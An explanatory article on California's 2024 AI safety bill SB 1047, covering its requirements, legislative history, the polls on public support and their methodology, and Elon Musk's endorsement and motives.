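# Elon Musk, Hollywood figures and public polling in support of California's SB 1047

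## What SB 1047 would have required, and its path to the governor in 2024

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote it. The legislature passed it at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. AI companies and scientists argued over the bill for months. Its supporters outside AI research included Elon Musk, labour unions, advocacy groups and more than 125 entertainers. Pollsters also surveyed Californians about it.

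"Frontier" models are the most advanced AI systems of their time. In *All Eyes on Sacramento*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Kohler (2024) contrasts SB 1047 with other state AI laws, which mostly deal with the output of finished systems. Utah, for instance, requires generative AI systems to tell consumers that they are synthetic, and Colorado requires the makers and users of high-risk systems to prevent discrimination. SB 1047 would have applied earlier, starting before a company began training a model.

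### Covered models and critical harm

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a covered model as one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and cost more than $100 million at average market prices for cloud computing. A model that cost $150 million to train but stayed under the computing threshold would not have been covered. At the time, no publicly known model had exceeded that threshold.

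Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on additional data, could also have produced a covered model. A company that fine-tuned a covered model would have created a new one if the work took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have reset the computing thresholds every year. The dollar amounts were set in the statute and would have changed only with inflation, so the agency could not have extended the bill to cheap models by regulation alone.

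The developers of these models had to guard against "critical harm", a term that covered four kinds of disaster:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
- casualties or damage on the same scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, in ways that would be a serious crime if a person did them;
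- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

In each case the model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, such as chemistry in a library book.

Many common worries about AI fell outside this definition. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, complained that the bill addressed hypothetical problems rather than demonstrable ones such as misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes and lost jobs. According to Kohler, Wiener replied that other bills dealt with many of those problems.

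### What a developer would have owed

Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the company would test whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm, how the tests accounted for changes others might later make to the model, and when the company would shut the model down. It had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. The company also had to publish a copy, redacting only to protect public safety, trade secrets and legally confidential information, and show the attorney general the full version on request.

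The bill would also have required the developer to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the model's training and every copy and derivative under the developer's control. This requirement did not cover copies that other people had downloaded.

Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for third parties to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance.

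The bill generally required developers to take reasonable care, the test used in negligence law. To decide whether a developer had done so, a court would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, whether it had followed that protocol, how the protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. No single factor was conclusive. A developer with a well-written protocol could still have been in breach, and a disaster alone would not have proved that it was.

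From 2026, the bill would have required each developer to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the audit report. A chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. Developers would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about a safety incident, such as a theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that raised the risk of a critical harm.

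Under the bill's whistleblower clauses, a developer could not stop employees from telling the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner that the company was breaking the rules, or punish them for doing so. The same protection covered employees who reported that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model was too small for the bill to cover and the company had broken no law. Contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks counted as employees.

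The bill would also have required companies that rent out very large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model. It called for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, if the legislature provided the money.

The attorney general would have been the main enforcer, able to sue over any violation and seek damages or a court order to stop it. Fines of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 percent for later violations, would have applied only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, or damage to or theft of property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The harm did not have to reach the $500 million threshold. A company that failed to publish its protocol would have faced a court order but no percentage fine if nobody was hurt and there was no imminent threat.

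Two hypothetical companies show how this would have worked. The first is a startup that spends $5 million training a model. That is $95 million below the cost threshold, so the model would not be covered and the startup would have none of the duties above. It would also have none of them if it spent the $5 million fine-tuning a large company's covered model, because that is half the fine-tuning threshold.

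The second company spends $200 million on a model above 10^26 operations. It must meet every requirement: the protocol, the shutdown capability, the tests before release, the yearly audit, the signed statement, the incident reports and the protections for staff. If it neglects its own security rules, and thieves take the model and use it to wreck a water plant, the attorney general could seek damages and a fine. If the whole $200 million went on computing, the fine could be up to $20 million for a first violation and up to $60 million for a later one.

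### From introduction to the governor's desk

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Three organisations sponsored it, which in California means they formally backed the bill and helped write and promote it. They were the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that works on catastrophic risk; Encode Justice, a youth group; and Economic Security California Action. The sponsors did not all have the same concerns. In Economic Security California Action's *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024), its director, Teri Olle, presented the bill as a check on technology companies that had put profit ahead of the public for decades.

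The Senate passed the first version on 21 May. The vote was 32–1, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an official analysis for a June hearing. Resistance grew over the summer, and on 15 August Wiener accepted amendments that met some of the industry's objections. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists the new versions under 19 and 22 August.

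The amendments changed oversight the most. Earlier drafts would have created a Frontier Model Division, a state office that issued guidance and received developers' certifications of their own compliance. The amendments removed it and left enforcement to the attorney general. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had a smaller role, approving the Government Operations Agency's regulations.

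| | Before the August amendments | After them |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | The attorney general, with a nine-member board to approve regulations |
| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| False statements to the state | Criminal penalties for perjury | No perjury penalties |
| Enforcement before any harm | Wider powers | Fines tied to actual harm or an imminent threat |

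Kohler notes that some advocates of regulation thought the final bill was watered down. It still required developers of the biggest models to plan for catastrophic risks and test for them. The date of a poll on SB 1047 matters a good deal, because a question about a new state agency for AI describes the bill as it stood in May or July but not the version that reached Newsom.

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, according to the official record, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024). Those totals include seven ayes and seven noes that members added later in the day. Published tallies differ, partly because a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, gave the result as 49–15. Two Republicans, Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron, voted in favour.

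Because the Assembly had changed the text, the bill went back to the Senate, which approved it on 29 August. The announcement from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, gives the vote as 29–9, while some later tallies give 30–9. Both counts include nine votes against, up from one in May. The bill reached Governor Newsom on 9 September, and he had until the end of the month to decide.

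### Who stood on each side

Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all expected to fall under the bill, opposed it, as did technology trade associations, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI scientist at Stanford University. Lofgren and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, also opposed it, although both are Democrats and their party controlled the state legislature. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning, supported the bill. Bengio called it "a bare minimum for effective regulation". Anthropic, a developer that the bill would have regulated, first asked for changes and got some of them. It then gave what Kohler calls measured support, arguing that serious misuse of AI might be only one to three years away and that neither the market nor Congress was likely to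 deal with it in time.

Opponents mainly argued that the bill would slow innovation by regulating how companies build models, and that the law should instead address harmful uses. OpenAI added that weapons and national security were matters for the federal government. Wiener said he would welcome a strong federal law that replaced his own. The strongest objection concerned open models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and alter them. A company can't control what others do with a model after publishing its weights, but its duty of reasonable care under the bill extended to derivatives, including copies whose safeguards someone else had removed. Critics feared that companies would respond by keeping their models closed, and that startups and universities, which had no duties under the bill themselves, would lose the free models they built on. Li warned that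 nobody would want to build on a model that its maker might have to switch off.

Wiener replied that the shutdown duty covered only models under the developer's own control, and that anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning could take on a developer's duties. Under the final text, this answers most of the shutdown objection, at least for downloaded models, but a startup that rents access to a model on its maker's servers could still lose it overnight. The worry about liability for other people's alterations is harder to dismiss, and Bengio did not really try to. He argued that open models carry a risk of irreversible harm, that terms of service forbidding illegal activity do nothing about it, and that the bill still left companies free to choose their own designs and tests.

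Newsom had still taken no position when Kohler wrote on 11 September, and the experts could not settle the matter for him. Distinguished scientists disagreed about the bill, most of the large companies opposed it, and senior figures in his own party had come out against it even though the party's legislators had passed it. The bill's supporters therefore had an obvious reason to show that people outside the scientific dispute wanted it signed.

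## What the polls asked and found, May to September 2024

Pollsters asked voters about SB 1047 in at least nine polls between May and September 2024. Supporters far outnumbered opponents in eight. Opponents led in the ninth, which the California Chamber of Commerce, a business association fighting the bill, publicised in August. Most of the difference between that poll and the others comes from what respondents read before they answered.

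Much of the polling came from the bill's supporters. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's sponsors, commissioned David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) in May. Economic Security Project Action, the national affiliate of another sponsor, commissioned YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) in September. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours AI regulation, ran three polls. It published the first two as *New Poll* in July and *Poll* in early August. The journalist Garrison Lovely reported the third, from late August, in The American Prospect. AIPI says its job is to "both gauge and shape public opinion". It had earlier worked with Encode Justice, later a sponsor of the bill, on *Poll Finds Majority of Californians Back Safeguards on AI Usage* (2023).

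Bold Decision conducted the poll that the Chamber promoted. Its partner Adam Rosenblatt reported 46 percent against the bill and 28 percent for it in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024). In September, AIPI tried to settle the argument by writing a questionnaire with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. AIPI published the results as *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

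Two polls came from organizations not involved in the dispute over the bill. Researchers at three California universities asked about SB 1047 in a long election survey, which Hetrick (2024) described in *Poll* the day after the veto. The Latino Community Foundation (2024) surveyed 902 of the state's Latino voters, 75 percent of whom supported the bill, according to Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). The table lists the other eight polls, with a dash where the published summary or press report omits a detail.

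| Poll | Dates in 2024 | Sample | Behind the poll | Arguments shown | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research | 18–22 May | 800 likely California voters | Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | None against | 77% | – |
| AIPI, July | 9 July | 1,000 California voters | AIPI | Both sides | 59% | 20% |
| AIPI, early August | 4–5 August | 1,000 California voters | AIPI | Both sides | 65% | 25% |
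| Chamber poll (Rosenblatt) | 9–12 August | 1,005 likely California voters | Promoted by the California Chamber of Commerce | Only against | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI, late August (The American Prospect) | Late August | California voters | AIPI | Both sides | 70% | – |
| YouGov | 11–13 September | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | Economic Security Project Action | None against | 78% | 12% |
| University poll (Hetrick) | 12–25 September | 1,685 likely California voters | Researchers at three universities | – | 56.9% | 14.7% |
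| Collaborative poll (AIPI) | 13–14 September | 1,018 likely California voters | AIPI with Dean Ball | Both sides | 62% | 25% |

### Descriptions with no opposing case

David Binder Research told voters in its poll that companies building "the next generation of most powerful AI systems" would have to test them before release. If a test showed that a system could cause a catastrophe, such as "shutting down the power grid or creating biological weapons", the company would have to add reasonable safeguards or answer to the attorney general. The description gave no indication that the proposal had costs or opponents. Of those polled, 77 percent supported the proposal, including 55 percent who supported it strongly. Support rose to 82 percent after voters received more detail about its core provisions. Entertainers later cited the 77 percent figure to Newsom.

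YouGov used almost the same paragraph in September, with a new opening about the bill's possible "national impacts", and 78 percent were in favour. Two different electorates therefore gave nearly the same answer to nearly the same text, four months apart and with the bill amended in between. The polls probably measured how much people like safety testing, since few will object to a company checking whether its product can help make a biological weapon.

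YouGov then asked whether Newsom should sign the bill or reject it, and 80 percent chose signing. This question had no "not sure" option, although 10 percent had just said they were unsure about the bill itself. AIPI offered that option in July, and 52 percent chose signing, 14 percent a veto and 34 percent "not sure", according to the full results in the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). Among those who chose an answer other than "not sure", 79 percent wanted Newsom to sign, almost the same as YouGov's figure. The missing option may therefore explain much of the difference between the two results. A campaign page for the bill, *Help spread the word!*, went further and stated that "80% of Americans" supported it.

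AIPI's July question included supporters' arguments about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and opponents' arguments that the bill would "needlessly create red tape", push companies out of California and hit small and open-source developers hardest. Support was 59 percent, 18 points lower than in the Binder poll. The two firms sampled voters differently, so wording may not explain all of the gap. The July poll allows a cleaner comparison, because the same 1,000 people backed the bill's requirement for safety measures by 74 percent to 5 when they saw it without arguments.

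AIPI presented a fairly weak version of the opposing case. It included the charge that supporters were "fear mongering", which is closer to an insult than an argument, and left out the claim that AI should be a federal matter. Respondents still learned that some people opposed the bill and roughly why.

### The Chamber poll

Respondents to the Chamber's poll read that SB 1047 would create a state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed" and would expose "small startup companies" to fines that could reach "tens of millions of dollars" if they did not carry out "orders from state bureaucrats". They also read that some people said such rules would drive companies, investment and jobs out of California. The question included no argument from supporters and did not mention safety, testing or catastrophe.

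Parts of the question were defensible. The Frontier Model Division was still in the bill during fieldwork, which ended three days before Wiener agreed to drop the division, although its powers fell well short of deciding how anyone may develop AI. Fines on that scale were also possible for the largest models. But the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and a company that spends that much on one model is not a small startup. The reference to small startups was the most misleading part of the question, because it presented voters with sympathetic victims the bill did not affect.

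Respondents had already read in the preceding question that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and "up to 11 million new jobs" within five years. The state had about 18 million payroll jobs in total. Rosenblatt's summary reported that likely voters "express great concern" about the effect of laws like SB 1047 on innovation and jobs, but none of the five questions in the memo asked about that concern, which was in the text the pollster had written for respondents to read.

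The Chamber gave its result to Politico's California newsletter just before the final Assembly vote but did not at first publish the full poll. Lovely obtained the wording and printed it in The American Prospect. Wiener called it "the most over the top, manipulative push poll question I've ever seen" and said it described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill told Lovely it was surprising that opposition reached only 46 percent after such a question. Denise Davis replied for the Chamber that the question came directly from the bill's language and pointed to the passages on financial penalties, which support what the question said about fines but not what it said about small startups.

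Strictly, a push poll is a telephone campaign that spreads a hostile message under cover of a survey, with little interest in the answers. Bold Decision interviewed an ordinary sample and published its findings, so the term doesn't quite fit. Campaigns often test their messages this way, and the result is useful if described correctly, as the response of likely voters who had heard only the opponents' case, in an inaccurate form: 46 percent opposed the bill, 28 percent still supported it and 26 percent were neutral. The Chamber instead presented this as what Californians thought of SB 1047.

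AIPI's early August poll is the best comparison with the Chamber poll, because it took place less than a week earlier and concerned the same version of the bill. Support was 65 percent in the AIPI poll and 28 percent in the Chamber poll. Californians can't have changed their minds on that scale in a few days, so many of them evidently had no settled view of SB 1047 and formed one from the paragraph the pollsters gave them.

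### The collaborative poll

Ball and AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, wrote the September questions together to answer such complaints. In Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, Scott Alexander, a blogger who supported the bill, called this an adversarial collaboration. Their opening question listed safety protocols, audits, certification, a new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general. It then gave the opponents' argument that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI, which they considered essential for competition and even for safety research. The supporters' argument, about cyberattacks and biological weapons, came second. The question stated the opposing view much better than AIPI had in July, and 62 percent still supported the bill, while 25 percent opposed it. Majorities of Democrats (68 percent), independents (58) and Republicans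 (53) were in favour.

The supporters' lead shrank as the questionnaire went on. Respondents read further arguments, including the opponents' claims that laws should deal with current harms and that long-term risks were a national matter. Asked which side they agreed with more, 54 percent chose the supporters and 28 percent the opponents. The list of supporters they saw next included most of the state legislature, the *Los Angeles Times*, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) California. The list of opponents included Nancy Pelosi, San Francisco's mayor London Breed, academic and civil society groups, and many AI startups and investors. After seeing both lists, 48 percent sided with the supporters, 33 percent sided with the opponents, and 19 percent were unsure.

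| Collaborative poll | For the bill or its supporters | Against | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a description and brief arguments | 62% | 25% | 37 points |
| After further arguments | 54% | 28% | 26 points |
| After named supporters and opponents | 48% | 33% | 15 points |

AIPI's headline gave the opening result as "2.5x more voters". The ratio in the last row is about 1.5. The rows are not perfectly comparable, because asking which side voters agree with more is different from asking whether they support a bill, but the direction is fairly clear. A well-funded opposition campaign would probably have narrowed the majority, although nothing in this poll shows it becoming a minority.

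The poll cannot show whether Musk's endorsement helped or hurt support for the bill. In the last row, support fell from 61 to 50 percent among Democrats between the second question and the third, and went from 46 to 47 percent among Republicans. This pattern fits Musk putting Democrats off and reassuring Republicans, but it also fits Democrats following Pelosi and Breed. Respondents saw all these names at once, along with new arguments about public safety and the burden on startups. To isolate Musk's effect, the pollsters would have had to show a random half of the sample the same list without his name, which they did not do.

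On another question, 31 percent of respondents were mainly concerned about the concentration of AI in a few large companies, the worry opponents raised most often, while 54 percent were more concerned about bad actors using AI for malicious purposes.

The collaborative and Chamber polls asked different questions about who should regulate AI. Rosenblatt reported that 51 percent of likely voters in the Chamber poll thought AI policy was "best addressed" at the federal level and 25 percent at the state level. In the collaborative poll, 47 percent wanted California to take the lead if Congress remained inactive, and 34 percent thought that only the federal government should handle the matter. These results are compatible, since a voter could prefer a national law but want a state law until one passes, as Wiener did. Congress had not passed a national law, so the collaborative poll's question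 was closer to the choice Newsom faced.

### How much the margins of error allow

A margin of error describes how far a result may be off because the pollster questioned a sample instead of everyone. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the usual 95 percent margin on a result near 50 percent is about 98/√*n* percentage points, or ±3.1 points for 1,000 people. AIPI reported ±4.9 points for its 1,000 people in early August, so the poll was only about as precise as a simple random sample of 400.

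The likely reason is weighting. If a sample contains too few young men, for example, the pollster counts each young man's answers more heavily, so the total depends more on a small number of people. YouGov published its adjustment for this. It multiplies the margin by √(1 + *CV*²), where *CV* measures how much the weights vary. *CV* was 0.37, so the margin for 1,136 people grew from ±2.9 to ±3.1 points.

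The margins of error for the Chamber poll (±3.09 points) and Binder's poll (±3.5) are exactly what the simple formula gives. They look smaller than AIPI's partly because they don't account for weighting. The Public Policy Institute of California's *Californians and Their Government* (2024) did account for it, and reported ±3.7 points for 1,071 likely voters, a slightly larger sample than the Chamber's.

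Lovely wrote in The Guardian after the veto that majorities in statewide polls "rose over time". Support in AIPI's polls rose from 59 percent in July to 65 percent in early August, but that 6-point rise could be chance. The two polls had margins of error of 5.2 and 4.9 points, so the margin on the difference between them is √(5.2² + 4.9²), or about 7 points. Opposition also rose, from 20 to 25 percent, as fewer people answered "not sure". Among those who took a side, support fell from about 75 to 72 percent.

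The 70 percent in late August is harder to attribute to chance. It is 11 points above the July figure, a difference outside the margin of error even if the August poll was no more precise than July's. But in September, using different questions, the collaborative poll found 62 percent and the university poll 57 percent. Support may have risen over the summer, but the polls as a whole do not show a steady increase.

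Wiener's office also overstated a subgroup result when it said in a California Senate District 11 press release that tech workers were even more likely than the general public to support the bill. AIPI's July poll found 64 percent support among tech workers and 59 percent among the general public. Even if one respondent in five worked in tech, the margin of error for that group would have been about ±12 points, too large to conclude that tech workers were more supportive. Only 17 percent of tech workers opposed the bill, which gives some reason to doubt that they were solidly against it.

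A poll's margin of error does not account for bias from a slanted question. PPIC warns that wording, question order and timing can all affect results, and the Chamber poll raises all three problems. Kaufman (2018), writing about election polling, adds that if published polls influence how people behave, campaigns have good reason to produce biased ones. That incentive applies to the bill's sponsors as much as to the Chamber. The university poll is therefore valuable, even though Hetrick's article describes its question without quoting it. It found 57 percent support, the lowest in any poll except the Chamber's, but still almost four supporters for every opponent.

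### What the polls did not measure

None of the published summaries shows how many respondents had heard of SB 1047 before the interview. The closest figure is from the Chamber poll, in which 87 percent had heard "a lot" or "some" about artificial intelligence, though not necessarily about the bill. The large "not sure" groups in July suggest that many people had little information on which to base an answer. On the Frontier Model Division, for instance, 53 percent were in favour, 13 percent against and 34 percent unsure.

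This makes some of AIPI's more detailed claims doubtful. In early August, 56 percent wanted to keep the Division and 16 percent wanted to remove it, and Colson cited an "undeniable public mandate" for the stronger version of the bill. Wiener removed the Division within two weeks, and AIPI's next poll found 70 percent support for the bill. Voters may have liked the Division when someone described it to them, but there is no sign that removing it reduced their support.

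The polls are also weak evidence that anyone would have voted on the issue. When AIPI asked in July, 38 percent said they would be more likely to re-elect a state representative who backed the bill, 16 percent said they would be more likely to vote against one, and 47 percent said it would make no difference. But respondents did not have to weigh AI against other issues. In the Latino Community Foundation poll, eight in ten said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supported regulating AI, yet the same voters overwhelmingly named the cost of living, housing and jobs as the top issues. AIPI itself acknowledged, in describing its mission, that AI was "less salient as a political issue than other topics". Newsom could reasonably conclude that many people would dislike a veto but very few would change their vote because of it.

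### Polls since the veto

Pollsters have kept finding majorities for AI regulation. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports that 59 percent of 1,022 voters surveyed nationally opposed that provision. Republicans opposed it by 50 percent to 31. Seventy-three percent of all respondents wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI, which fits the reading of the 2024 state-versus-federal results above.

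The Carnegie Endowment (2025) surveyed 1,601 California adults that summer and reported that they wanted government to make AI companies test their most advanced systems and provide detailed plans for preventing harm. Those were two of SB 1047's main requirements, but respondents also wanted the industry to help set the guidelines. The following year, Tech Oversight Project's *TOP-PPP POLL* (2026) found similar views among 866 likely voters in Congressman Jay Obernolte's Republican district in southern California, where majorities opposed weakening the state's protections against catastrophic AI risk. Tech Oversight Project is an advocacy group campaigning against Obernolte's bill to limit state AI laws.

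Most of this later polling has the same weakness as the 2024 polls: organisations that had taken a position on the issue paid for it. In July 2026 the Boston broadcaster GBH reported on an Anthropic-sponsored survey of Massachusetts voters. Three-quarters supported a state AI bill, and most wanted Massachusetts to lead on safety standards without waiting for other states or the federal government. Support for nine specific rules, such as reporting urgent safety problems within 24 hours and fines of up to $1 million per violation, averaged 56 percent.

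## Elon Musk's endorsement of 26 August 2024, and Musk's record since

Elon Musk endorsed SB 1047 on 26 August 2024, two days before the Assembly voted on it and while the two sides were still arguing over the polls. He posted the endorsement on X, the social network he owns. Musk also runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and in 2023 he founded xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot.

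The post was short and hedged. Fox Business reported in *Elon Musk endorses California AI regulation bill* that Musk called the decision "a tough call" that would upset some people, and wrote that "all things considered" California "should probably pass" the bill. He added that he had advocated AI regulation for over 20 years, "just as we regulate any product/technology that is a potential risk". This is a reason to regulate AI in general, but Musk did not explain why California should pass this particular bill or mention any of its provisions.

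Business Insider's *Elon Musk says he's backing California's controversial AI bill* (2024) reported that Musk went a little further in later posts. He wrote that supporting the bill was a "bitter pill" but that he was "just being consistent", and that xAI's staff worked mainly in Palo Alto, "so this affects us too". The bill would have applied to any company doing business in California, as The Nation (2024) had explained earlier that month, so xAI's location mattered less than Musk implied, and the size of its models mattered more. The company had just opened a large computing cluster in Memphis, and the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, later counted xAI among the few developers with a model above 10^26 operations, the computing threshold in both SB 1047 and SB 53, Wiener's narrower bill of 2025. Musk was therefore endorsing rules that his company would probably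 have had to follow fairly soon.

### The quarrel with Wiener and Newsom

Six weeks before he endorsed the bill, Musk was attacking California's government. On 16 July he announced that SpaceX would move its headquarters from Hawthorne to Starbase, Texas, and that X would move from San Francisco to Austin. According to KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, he said the "final straw" was a law Newsom had signed the day before, which stopped school districts from requiring staff to tell parents when a child changed gender identification.

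In replies reported in CBS News' *Elon Musk says X, SpaceX headquarters will relocate to Texas from California*, Newsom wrote "You bent the knee" above an old post in which Donald Trump boasted that he could have made Musk beg. Wiener wrote that California had "literally made you with taxpayer subsidies" and asked whether the relocation would be a "fake temper tantrum move".

Musk was also an unlikely supporter of the bill because he had endorsed Trump for president three days before that announcement. In June, Semafor's *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts* (2024) had reported that the bill's backers wanted a state law partly because a second Trump administration might undo federal work on AI safety.

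In KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'*, Wiener acknowledged that he and Musk were not fans of each other. But he said they had common ground on AI safety, and that the endorsement was "very consistent" with Musk's history.

Musk was insulting Wiener again about a month after the endorsement. LGBTQ Nation (2024) reported in October that he had called Wiener an "utter scumbag" over a photograph of him at San Francisco's Folsom Street Fair, which takes place at the end of September. Politico's report on the veto, *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024), gets the order wrong when it describes Musk as backing the bill despite having used those words.

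### Dan Hendrycks's part in it

Dan Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm was one of the bill's sponsors, and was also safety adviser to Musk's company xAI. Semafor had pointed out the connection in its June report.

Hendrycks wrote in TIME the week of the Assembly vote, in *California's Draft AI Law Would Protect More Than Just People*, that he had spoken to Musk about the bill a few days before the post and explained why he thought it important. Musk then asked to read the text, to make sure that it was fair and that nobody could abuse it, and endorsed it the next day. Hendrycks contrasted this with other corporate leaders, who consult lawyers and public relations teams before taking a position on safety legislation.

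The account is plausible, but Hendrycks had an interest in how Musk looked. The article mentions his role at the Center for AI Safety but not his role at xAI, which might have helped readers judge his praise of Musk's "quick decision-making". Musk may also have decided without studying the bill closely. The legislature had published the final amendments only on 22 August, and he had spent a day on a long, technical text, which would fit his use of the word "probably".

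### Three explanations of the motive

Wiener and Hendrycks both attributed the endorsement to Musk's long-standing beliefs, and the public record mostly supports them. Musk said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2014 that AI needed some regulatory oversight. In July 2017 he urged US state governors to regulate it before something went wrong. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking companies to stop training the most powerful systems for six months. These calls go back ten years, not the "over 20" he claimed in his post, but the first two came well before xAI existed or Wiener wrote his bill.

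Musk's actions as a businessman fit less well. Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024) suggested that his motives "could be more complicated than a simple desire for regulation", because he had called for the six-month pause while his own AI projects went ahead, often with fewer safeguards than those of his rivals. Musk incorporated xAI in the same month he signed the pause letter. This is a fair criticism of his consistency but a weaker explanation of the endorsement, since a company with few safeguards would have had to do more work than its competitors to comply with SB 1047.

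Other critics suspected that Musk wanted to hold back his competitors. He had a grudge against one of them, OpenAI, which opposed the bill. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*, recalled that Musk co-founded the company in 2015, fell out with its chief executive, Sam Altman, and had by then sued it twice.

The most specific version of the charge appeared in a reply to Musk's post, where one critic speculated, according to the cryptocurrency news site Coinlive, that Musk favoured regulation now that he had finished his own data centre. But the bill put no limit on building data centres, and its main duties began before a company trained a new covered model, so they would have applied to any large model xAI trained in Memphis. The bill would also have done little to help xAI catch up with OpenAI, because both companies would have faced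 the same tests and audits. Bindu Reddy, who runs the AI company Abacus.AI, by contrast asked why Musk would want to hurt xAI's prospects, according to a report on the news feed of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

Rivalry may still have made the endorsement easier. Musk lost little by annoying OpenAI, Meta and the investors who opposed the bill, and he may have expected it to hurt the market leader more than its competitors. But nobody produced evidence that he reasoned this way, and the bill would plainly have burdened xAI.

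Hendrycks's influence best explains the timing. Wiener had introduced the bill in February, and Musk endorsed it only in late August, within days of their conversation. Musk could still have endorsed it out of belief, since he had presumably taken on a safety adviser because he already worried about AI. Most likely, he already favoured regulation in general, and an adviser he trusted persuaded him to support this particular bill at a useful moment.

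### What the endorsement was worth

On 15 August, The Nation reported that none of the major AI companies supported SB 1047. Anthropic sent Newsom a cautious letter a week later, and then Musk, whose company xAI expected to fall under the bill, endorsed it. xAI doesn't seem to have issued its own statement. The Future of Life Institute's survey of company positions, *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025), lists only Musk's post for xAI.

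The blogger Scott Alexander was more excited about Musk's endorsement than any other. Opponents in Silicon Valley had presented SB 1047 as the work of nanny-state Democrats who wanted to crush progress. That charge was hard to make against Musk, who builds rockets and had just quarrelled with California's Democrats over a different law.

This was a good answer to technology investors, but the decision on the bill lay mainly with Democratic legislators and a Democratic governor, who had reason to doubt a recommendation from an ally of Trump. A fellow Democrat, San Francisco mayor London Breed, sent a letter opposing the bill on the same Monday that Musk endorsed it, according to Government Technology's *California AI Bill Attracts Famous Critics, Supporters*. The September poll that listed Musk among the bill's supporters could not separate his effect from that of the other supporters it named.

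No legislator is known to have credited Musk with changing their vote. A bill needs 41 of the Assembly's 80 votes, and the initial count was 41–9, so one or two converts could in theory have decided it. But seven more members added their support later that day, giving the bill votes to spare. Only two Republicans voted for it, fewer than one would expect if Musk had carried much weight with the party he had just backed in the presidential race. Opposition in the Senate was also higher three days after his post than it had been in May.

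There is even less sign that he influenced Newsom. Fortune (2024) listed Musk among the bill's supporters in its report on the veto, and Politico called him an "unlikely ally" of Wiener's. Neither described any effect on the governor, who had publicly mocked Musk in July.

### Silence on SB 53, and two lawsuits

Wiener also wrote SB 53, which again dealt with the largest models but imposed lighter duties than SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed it. The Future of Life Institute found that, up to November 2025, xAI had taken no public position on SB 53, on New York's similar RAISE Act or on "preemption", the proposal that federal law should override state AI laws. OpenAI and Meta had also taken no public position on SB 53, so xAI's silence was not unusual for the industry. It was a change for Musk, though, who had described his support for SB 1047 as consistent with views he had held for 20 years and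 could easily have endorsed the milder bill too.

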